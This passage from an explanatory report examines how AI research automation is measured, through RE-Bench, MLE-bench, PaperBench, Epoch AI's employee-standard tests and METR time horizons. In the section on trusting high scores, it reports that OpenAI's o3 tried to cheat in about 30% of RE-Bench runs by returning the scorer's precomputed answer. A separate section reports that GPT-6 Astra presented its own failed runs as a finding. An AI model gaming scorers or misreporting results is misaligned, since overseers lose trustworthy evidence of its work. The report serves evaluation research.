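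These terms are a reasonable compromise. Readers have to take METR's word for much of the evidence, but they know where they are doing so. METR saw the redacted evidence but writes that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

A task index would be easier to audit than the overall pace of research. Evaluators could draw 200 tasks at random from the 15,000, rate them without knowing Claude's ratings, and trace each one through the records. With that sample, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about six percentage points. They could publish the result without describing the tasks, so rival developers would learn almost nothing from it.

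Anthropic says it plans a broader arrangement, in which evaluators from several independent organisations will work inside the company with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, including the automation index. Evaluators who stay could watch the basket change and notice when a new judge shifts the ratings, which a visitor would probably miss. Using several organisations also reduces the risk that one evaluator becomes too dependent on the company's goodwill. But Anthropic will still be in charge of its own inspection, and if the new evaluators get the same terms as METR, the company will still be able to redact whatever it considers confidential.

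Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build confidential reporting systems for figures that companies will not release to the public, such as those on subversion incidents, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, the distribution of computing power and the capital share. They propose that governments might publish totals for the whole industry. Totals offer less confidentiality when there are only a few frontier companies. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the combined figure for the other two. An agency could respond by publishing ranges or delaying the figures.

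In a January 2026 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner and colleagues warn that without required disclosure, research could accelerate enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside. Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, and faster progress could widen the gap between what they have and what the public can see. When the report appeared, the public depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some early transparency laws existed, but they did not focus on how far companies had automated their research.

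CSET recommends that companies, researchers and policymakers collect existing indicators more systematically and develop new ones. The indicators it considers include general measures of AI capability, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of automation inside the companies. It also identifies several ways policymakers could make the companies' figures more visible. The two companies have since published far more than before, which partly addresses CSET's complaint, but they did so voluntarily and each chose its own measures. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

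Such a law would need to fix the weights and the minimum level that counts as automated, and set a schedule for renewing the basket. If it only required each company to report the share of its research that AI leads, the invented team could comply with a figure of 40%, 80% or 90%. Lawmakers could leave the detailed list of tasks to the companies, since the work differs between them and changes quickly, as long as an evaluator can inspect the list.

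## What do RE-Bench and similar benchmarks test?

Outsiders without access to a company's internal records can still give its released models research problems and score the results. RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark, contains seven such problems, all of which human experts have also attempted. Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR presented it in *RE-Bench* (2024), where they wrote that no existing test of AI research skills combined high realism with a direct comparison to people.

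### Seven problems and one scale

METR calls each problem an environment. The solver gets a computer with working but mediocre code, a goal, and a program that scores the result. In almost every environment, the solver can check the score any number of times.

| Environment | Goal | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does | Running time |
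| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program for a graphics chip that computes running totals | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose word representations are scrambled | Prediction error |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Quality of the prediction |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentials | Prediction error |
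| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old model to answer questions as a chatbot | Share of comparisons won |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontests | Write prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the language Rust | Share of problems solved |

The script in the first environment takes about 300 seconds to train an existing model further on new examples. The solver has to find out what makes it slow. The script may load data slowly, save unneeded copies or leave chips idle, and the solver needs another timed run to test each fix. The faster script must still produce practically the same model, so training on fewer examples does not count.

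Seconds and prediction errors have no common unit, so METR converts all results to one scale. The starting code scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1:

score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

In the two timed environments, the formula uses the logarithm of the running time. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) gives figures for the fine-tuning script. The reference solution took 94 seconds and Gemini's took 47, so Gemini's score was:

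(ln 47 − ln 300) / (ln 94 − ln 300) ≈ 1.6

Because the score uses the logarithm of the time, each halving of the time earns the same credit, here about 0.6. A result worse than the starting code scores 0, because the solver could have submitted that code unchanged. The scale has no upper limit.

### Experts and agents in 2024

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Some experts came from METR's professional network, and others were graduate students or applicants for research engineering jobs. The experts improved on the starting code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. With only about ten attempts per environment, one unusually skilled expert could noticeably shift the human average for a single environment, so the averages across all seven are more reliable.

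The AI agents ran on some of the best public models of late 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Whether the agents or the humans did better depended on the total time allowed for each environment.

| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

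The agents started fast. They knew a great deal about machine learning, and they could write and test a solution more than ten times as quickly as a person. One agent wrote a faster program for the running totals than any of the experts did. People needed time to read the code and understand the problem, but then they were better than the agents at building on what they had learned. Some agents left old processes running until a chip's memory was full, then shrank their models instead of clearing the memory.

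Because agents gained little from long runs, METR often split their time into many short attempts and kept the best score. An agent with eight hours might make sixteen half-hour attempts. The human result for 32 hours was also a best score, from four experts who each worked for eight hours. If every expert attempt had an independent 24% chance of matching the reference solution, at least one of four would do so about 67% of the time (1 − 0.76⁴). Repetition helps most when the attempts differ, and dozens of copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, unlike four experts with different backgrounds.

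These details limit what the comparison can show. The experts' two-hour scores come from partway through attempts they had planned to last eight hours, so the comparison probably overstates the agents' early lead. The 32-hour result does not show what one person could do in four days, or how either side would handle a project of that length. Keeping the best of many attempts also works only if someone can easily tell which one is best. On a real project, a research lead may need weeks of computing to find the best of sixteen conflicting proposals.

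### RE-Bench in 2026

The models of 2024 are long out of date. According to Google DeepMind's model card, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on RE-Bench and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. Both averages are above 1, the score of a reference solution that three quarters of expert attempts failed to match. A model can average above 1 and still score well below 1 in some environments. Google DeepMind still judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its alert threshold for machine learning research, one of four risk domains in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

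Newer models may also have changed the relationship between time and performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how scores grow when models can use more computing power on each task. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, all six models compared were still improving at 10 million tokens. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. These results do not repeat the comparison with people, but they give good reason to doubt that agents would still fall behind between 8 and 32 hours.

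*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 tasks from AutoLab, a larger collection that follows the same design. Each task has deliberately poor starting code, an expert solution, a time limit and an automatic scorer. All seven models used the same software to run commands and edit files, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect the models. RE-Bench's original comparison paired models with different agent software. But AutoLab's scores run from 0 to 1, so a model that scores 1 can't show further improvement.

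RE-Bench has no such formal ceiling, but it can become saturated in two other ways. Gains eventually become small, since a fine-tuning script, for example, cannot run in zero seconds. Long before that, the scores can stop indicating whether an agent could replace a research engineer. In 2024 a low score was good evidence that an agent could not, but a score of 1.27 leaves the question open because the agent might still fail at parts of the job that RE-Bench doesn't test.

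Anthropic described this problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, so they no longer helped to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey that METR later criticised. On one test, which involved speeding up programs for AI chips, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new agent setup, exceeding the 300-fold that the company had equated with 40 hours of expert work. With the standard setup, it achieved less than half that 427-fold speed-up, so even a saturated test can understate what a model can do.

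Saturation is common well beyond AI research benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that AI is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. According to a summary in the newsletter State of AI, the paper found that nearly half of widely used language model benchmarks are already saturated, that a benchmark's age and test set size predict saturation best, and that keeping the questions private protects against saturation less than people assume.

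A saturated benchmark can still be used to measure things other than accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) revisits CORE-Bench, the saturated test of reproducing published results. An improved version still showed differences in agents' efficiency and reliability. In a small randomised experiment, people working with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone. The true gain was probably larger, since a fifth of the attempts without AI ran out of time. For a company deciding whether to use agents, these results are more informative than another accuracy score near 100%.

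### MLE-bench and PaperBench

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent trains a model, submits its predictions and receives the medal, if any, that a person with the same score would have won. Some competitions attracted thousands of teams, so the human comparison is much larger than RE-Bench's. In the original study, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary from spring 2026, gives a newer figure of 64.4%. It calls these wins, but the benchmark's main measure counts medals of any colour, and a top-40% finish can earn a bronze in a small competition. The models' training data may also have included discussions of the winning solutions.

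PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, asks agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. The agent has to understand the paper, write the programs and run the experiments. Rubrics developed with the papers' authors break this work into 8,316 items, and an AI judge marks them because an expert would need tens of hours for a single paper. PaperBench adds larger projects and partial credit, but its scoring is less certain. The best agent in the original study averaged 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, while an agent based on o1 scored 27%. As in RE-Bench, the agent led early and the people overtook it later. In December 2025, OpenAI used 30 of the Kaggle competitions and ten of the PaperBench papers to assess the risk of AI self-improvement from GPT-5.2-Codex.

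### Which parts of the job do they cover?

The table compares each benchmark with Epoch AI's six categories. The ratings are approximate, and "partly" often means that a benchmark includes a small or simplified version of the work.

| Benchmark | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyze | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| MLE-bench | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
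| PaperBench | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| CORE-Bench | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Epoch's Automation Reports | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

These benchmarks cover building best because it is easiest to score. Their experiments are small, so they only partly cover running experiments. For example, a RE-Bench agent monitors only its own short runs on one machine.

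A RE-Bench agent makes some decisions, such as whether to abandon an approach after two hours, but somebody else has chosen the question and the measure of success. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports the same criticism of RE-Bench and MLE-bench, which test whether agents can improve a fixed metric but not whether they can choose hypotheses. In the arithmetic project, such a benchmark could cover only the work that came after the researcher had decided to test the shortage of examples.

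The benchmarks also provide little evidence about which kind of research AI is accelerating. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies use research tests to compare how fast AI is automating safety research and capabilities research. Most RE-Bench environments reward faster programs or more accurate models, so higher scores would not show whether AI had become equally useful for finding dangerous behaviour. A company would need a separate set of safety problems, many of which have no simple score.

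### The standard for an employee

Epoch AI's Automation Reports start from work that people at the institute do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier test in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own tasks. The agents failed all of them, although he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

The October 2026 report covered 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

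In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the model met 100% of them, and Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In November, Hong tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and again none met the standard.

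The models often failed in ways that an ordinary benchmark might not detect. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The code worked and produced results, but the conclusion was wrong. Models were also better at suggesting promising research directions than at turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

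These results look worse than benchmark scores partly because a model can have a high average score and still rarely get everything right. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 35% of the time. Most benchmarks also have no pass mark that corresponds to acceptable work. RE-Bench comes closer because it has human reference solutions, but its agents can check their scores and try again, while a model in Epoch AI's test had to judge for itself when its work was good enough.

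Scores also depend on which tasks are included. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the institute now partly automates making such charts. If the other 11 tasks averaged 65%, keeping the chart task with a perfect score would have raised the average to 68%. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test difficult, but comparing scores across editions then understates the improvement.

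The 65% may also be somewhat harsh. A new employee with one attempt and no feedback would probably miss some requirements too, and Epoch AI could test this by having reviewers mark such attempts without knowing who made them. Epoch AI studies AI rather than training frontier models, so its tasks are weak evidence about work like repairing a large training run. They are much better evidence about research design and interpretation, which the other benchmarks mostly leave out.

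### Can a high score be trusted?

RE-Bench's main advantage is that its scores, such as running time or prediction error, do not depend on anyone's opinion. Its environments, human data and agent records are public, so researchers can repeat the test with each new model and inspect how an agent got its score. Company surveys and private automation indices allow neither. The human attempts also let readers compare an agent's score with human performance, which a percentage on an ordinary test does not. METR later used the RE-Bench environments for its first time-horizon estimates, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

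But an objective score can reward cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, or about 30%. In one run, the model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it as its own. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR thought agents might cheat more on RE-Bench because they could see exactly how it calculated their scores. Evaluators can read the records and remove such runs, as METR did, but the score then depends partly on human judgement.

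Some results, such as the gain from familiar-looking test problems in the arithmetic project, are misleading even though no cheating was involved. A good researcher treats such a gain as a problem and checks again. An agent told to maximise the test score has no reason to check, and it would get full credit on a benchmark that used those test problems.

Clear goals and fast feedback also make the benchmark tasks easier than most research. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase, without a clear definition of success. Benchmarks of other professional work have a similar weakness. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to imply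 full automation.

These features probably also make benchmark scores rise faster than research ability as a whole. Companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in RE-Bench. Practice at speeding up other programs should raise a model's score even if the company never trains it on the seven RE-Bench environments. The skill it gains is real, but it is a poor predictor of how well the model would choose a new research direction.

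METR has begun testing work that a program cannot easily score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the results. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Expert judgement costs more and is harder to repeat than a timed run, and the judges may disagree, but it provides better evidence about Decide and Design than another gain on RE-Bench would.

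## What does a time horizon show about working alone for days or weeks?

Every RE-Bench problem takes a person about a working day, so the benchmark can't show how agents handle longer work. METR's time horizon covers tasks from one second to more than a day, all measured by the time a skilled person needs. It is some of the best-known evidence about the speed of AI progress. It measures something narrower than the length of time an AI system can work alone, although people often read it that way.

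### From success rates to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined 170 tasks, nearly all from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time per task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the script |
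| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a fine-tuning script run faster |

Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, working 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable human times and estimated the length themselves.

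Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, an agent succeeded if it matched the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours. Finally, the team fitted a logistic curve, which predicts an agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

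*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Task length in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

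The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success changes slowly with task length. Halving a task's length from about two hours to one raises the chance of success by only about 15 percentage points, so reaching 80% takes several halvings. The change is slow because tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across the models in the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

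Someone who wants to delegate work unsupervised might care more about a 99% horizon. The curve puts GPT-5's at about half a minute, but that estimate is unreliable. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. He also warns against treating the 80% horizon as a separate measurement. It comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result.

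### A trend that became steeper

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. By 2025, o3 had reached 110 minutes. The horizons of the models in between lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon doubled at a fairly steady rate. Later estimates of that rate are higher.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
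| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the change in January came from a new version of the task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) had enlarged to 228 tasks. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Raising the recent estimates and lowering the old ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR considers the new suite better overall but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

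Kinniment and colleagues published the latest update on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is near the top of what the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected in January, when she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. In March, by which time she worked at METR, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

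The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing power. The November figure does not yet clearly show a slowdown.

However, equal multiples of time may not represent equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and let the difficulty of a task for AI vary freely with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily at other lengths. A model therefore needed to improve much less to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that progress can be uneven even when the line on the chart is steady. Going from a week to ten weeks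 may be harder or easier than the last tenfold increase.

### What "at least 16 hours" meant

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The tasks that the model completes half the time could therefore be anywhere from about one working day to nearly seven working days long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

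METR calculates such intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The interval widens when a few tasks strongly affect the result. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks that it fails, and the suite no longer had enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

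If a model solves 20 of the 31 long tasks, its success rate is 65%. Three fewer successes would lower that to 55%, which alone would shorten the estimated horizon by almost 40% if the curve were as steep as GPT-5's. The model also succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks available, so its 50% point lies beyond most of the data and depends on how the curve continues. This problem had already appeared in February, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

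Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them would take a lot of work. If METR wrote fifty 40-hour tasks and had four people attempt each, the timing alone would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. That is three times the human effort behind the entire original study, and some attempts would fail. A reply in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that such tasks would also be less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. The November update extends the range, but its longest tasks rely on estimates of human time.

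### Long tasks and long projects

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent can also run for days without doing a long task in METR's sense. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many agents could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

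Such tasks test part of long-horizon autonomy, because an agent has to keep track of its attempts, notice failures and change its approach. But METR's original tasks leave out several things that make a weeks-long project difficult, and Kwa and colleagues list most of them.

The tasks stay the same while the agents work on them. In the arithmetic project, by contrast, the research lead might decide in the second week that cheaper training matters more than accuracy, and a good researcher would then drop some of the planned runs. The agents also work alone. On a real team, a researcher has to find out when a colleague is changing the test problems, agree on a date for the switch, and rerun the earlier experiments. According to the January note, the original suite doesn't settle whether a three-year horizon would mean replacing a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager or doing the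 whole job without a manager.

Feedback can also take longer to arrive in AI research than in METR's tasks. A program scores each task as soon as the agent finishes, and in many tasks the agent can run its own checks along the way. In a research project, a poor choice of training data may become visible only after weeks of computing, when several later decisions already depend on it. Few of METR's tasks penalise a single mistake or require the agent to conserve a scarce resource, whereas a real training run does both.

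Errors can also accumulate over a long project. If GPT-5 made fatal mistakes at a constant rate and never recovered, its success rate would fall from 50% on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes to 9% on eight-hour tasks. The fitted curve gives 26%. Some long tasks may be easy for AI, but newer agents also recover better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that an early GPT-4 model had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon. Both weaknesses would ruin a long project, but the repetition had largely disappeared in a little over a year. Mistakes that an agent never notices are harder to recover from, and they matter more when no program scores the finished work.

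### People who are new to the code

The human times come from people who have never seen the project before. METR tested how much this matters by comparing contractors with the staff who maintained its own software on the same set of real problems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratios held for longer work, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between two and eight hours for a person who knows the project well. The ratios come from a handful of small repairs, though, and the gap probably narrows on longer tasks, because a newcomer who has a month can spend the first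 week learning the code. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone partly because that is roughly when new employees begin to be useful.

In a large codebase, an agent can read thousands of files faster than any newcomer, but it cannot read the reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why the team abandoned a simpler design two years ago.

### METR's tests of messier work

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether their trend depended on the tasks being unusually tidy. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, and the team found no sign of a plateau.

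This is good evidence against the idea that AI progress is confined to neat puzzles. It is weaker evidence about real projects, since a program could score even the messier half of the tasks and the agent did them alone. METR's test on its own code was closer to a real project, because the maintainers reviewed the agents' work as they would a colleague's and gave full marks only if they could accept the change as it stood. Three models from 2024 attempted six pieces of work, and all three models scored zero on the same three pieces. METR later found more generally that agents score substantially lower when a person judges the whole result than when an automatic test does. Code can pass every test and still lack documentation or be too tangled for anyone else to maintain.

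Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and ordinary computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that must read a badly labelled chart in the middle of a research project could therefore get stuck on a step that takes a person seconds.

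A METR-style curve through OpenAI's two October success rates for tasks delegated inside the company has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates METR's chart to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's internal data.

Naam is right that a horizon from METR's suite greatly overstates what a researcher can delegate without checking. The factor of 133 is much less certain. One of the two figures behind it was reconstructed from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, and 80% horizons are very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible or badly specified, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Much of the gap at 50% may come from differences in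 whose time is used to measure the tasks. If OpenAI's estimates of human time describe its own experienced staff, the 5-to-18-fold difference METR found between maintainers' and contractors' times is about the right size to explain this.

### Agents that keep working for 72 hours

A time horizon also doesn't show what an agent does with more time. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) studied this directly. ByteDance Seed, a research team at the Chinese company that created TikTok, built 134 tasks that would take human experts an average of 57.2 hours, and as many as 320. The largest group covers scientific problems and machine learning (39 tasks), followed by software engineering (36). Others include optimisation problems, professional documents, formal proofs and games.

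Each agent had at least 12 hours. It could test its work freely on its own machine, as a researcher would, and submit it to a separate system that ran hidden tests and returned a score or comments. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each attempted every task three times. The team also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

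score after t hours = S / (1 + (m / t)^β)

S is the score the agent would eventually approach, m is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β again sets the steepness. Suppose S is 60 points, m is two hours and β is 1. The agent has 30 points after two hours, 51 after twelve and 58 after seventy-two, so the last sixty hours add only 7 points. In a 12-hour run, a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within about one point.

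In 2024, agents gained little from long runs on RE-Bench. On *EdgeBench*, agents that continued with their accumulated experience did better than agents that started afresh. Models with longer context windows also retained more of what they had learned. Across models released since September 2025, agents' learning speed during a task doubled roughly every three months.

So current agents can make productive use of days, which is part of long-horizon autonomy. But the smooth curve is an average. On individual tasks, agents sometimes made no progress for hours before a sudden breakthrough, and sometimes their work got worse. The curve can't show work getting worse because it plots the best score so far, which never falls. If an agent damaged its own work on the third day, a company would need someone to notice and restore the earlier version.

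*EdgeBench* also defines success differently from METR's measure. An agent earns points for partial progress, so a run on a 57-hour task is not evidence of a 57-hour horizon. *EdgeBench* deliberately uses tasks with a fixed goal and regular, informative feedback. It is therefore a good test of learning from feedback, but it doesn't show how an agent would work for three days without any.

### A project made of finished tasks

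Task lists have no time dimension. Epoch AI's list has entries for fixing code, monitoring runs and analysing results. A company could rate each of these at level 5 even if its agents still failed at a project that combines them.

Suppose agents do all the work in the arithmetic project. One agent repairs the program that generated faulty examples and confirms that the new ones are correct. Another notices on the third day that the run has become unstable, and correctly restarts it from the last saved copy of the model, which had already trained on the faulty examples. A third agent analyses the scores without errors and reports that extra examples do not help. Each agent has done its task well, but the conclusion is wrong because none of them realised that the faulty examples had affected the saved copy. A human researcher who had followed the project from the beginning would have been more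 likely to realise this.

Small failure rates also add up across the steps of a project, but catching mistakes makes a large difference. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of twenty steps right, independent of the others, correcting half of its mistakes raises its chance of completing the project from 36% to 60%. Rating the steps one by one would give the same high marks in both cases, unless the list had an entry for catching mistakes made in other steps.

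METR's long tasks come closer to measuring this, because an agent gets credit only for finishing the whole task. But a single number of hours doesn't show which part of the work went wrong. The two methods could be combined fairly easily by adding whole projects of a day, a week and a month to a task list and rating how often AI completes each without correction. Companies already have the records to do this. The ratings for the smaller tasks would then help explain why the month-long projects fail.

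### Does the trend survive all this?

Defenders of time horizons can accept most of these criticisms because they care mainly about the slope, which is still right if every measurement is off by the same factor. If true horizons were ten times shorter than METR's, models would reach any given horizon about three and a third doublings later, which is about one year at 3.6 months per doubling. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has called METR's suite the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Neither a task list nor RE-Bench offers a comparable series from 2019 to the present.

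The slope has also held up well to re-analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The slope could still be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. The public data are not enough to test for this.

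In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the slope to forecast when the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, and their central estimate was mid-2029. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would get there around the middle of 2027. A one-month horizon would be strong evidence that AI can do month-long software tasks of the kind METR can specify and score. Forecasts much beyond a month depend heavily on assumptions. The January note points to a forecasting model in which a single parameter, which sets how the difficulty changes with each further doubling, can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

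The defence also requires the error to stay constant, which is its weakest part. METR found similar trends on its messier and tidier tasks, which supports the assumption, but Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI's success rates suggest that he is partly right. Fitting them in the same way as before gives a 50% horizon on delegated work of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. That estimate uses two points for each month, and changes in what researchers delegate may distort it. A forecast of when AI could run a month-long research project alone should start from figures like these, but so far they cover only seven months at one company.

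## Can any of these methods measure research taste?

An agent that can work alone for a month still needs research taste to spend that month on something worthwhile. Research taste has several parts, and the table illustrates four of them with the arithmetic project.

| Part of research taste | In the arithmetic project | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
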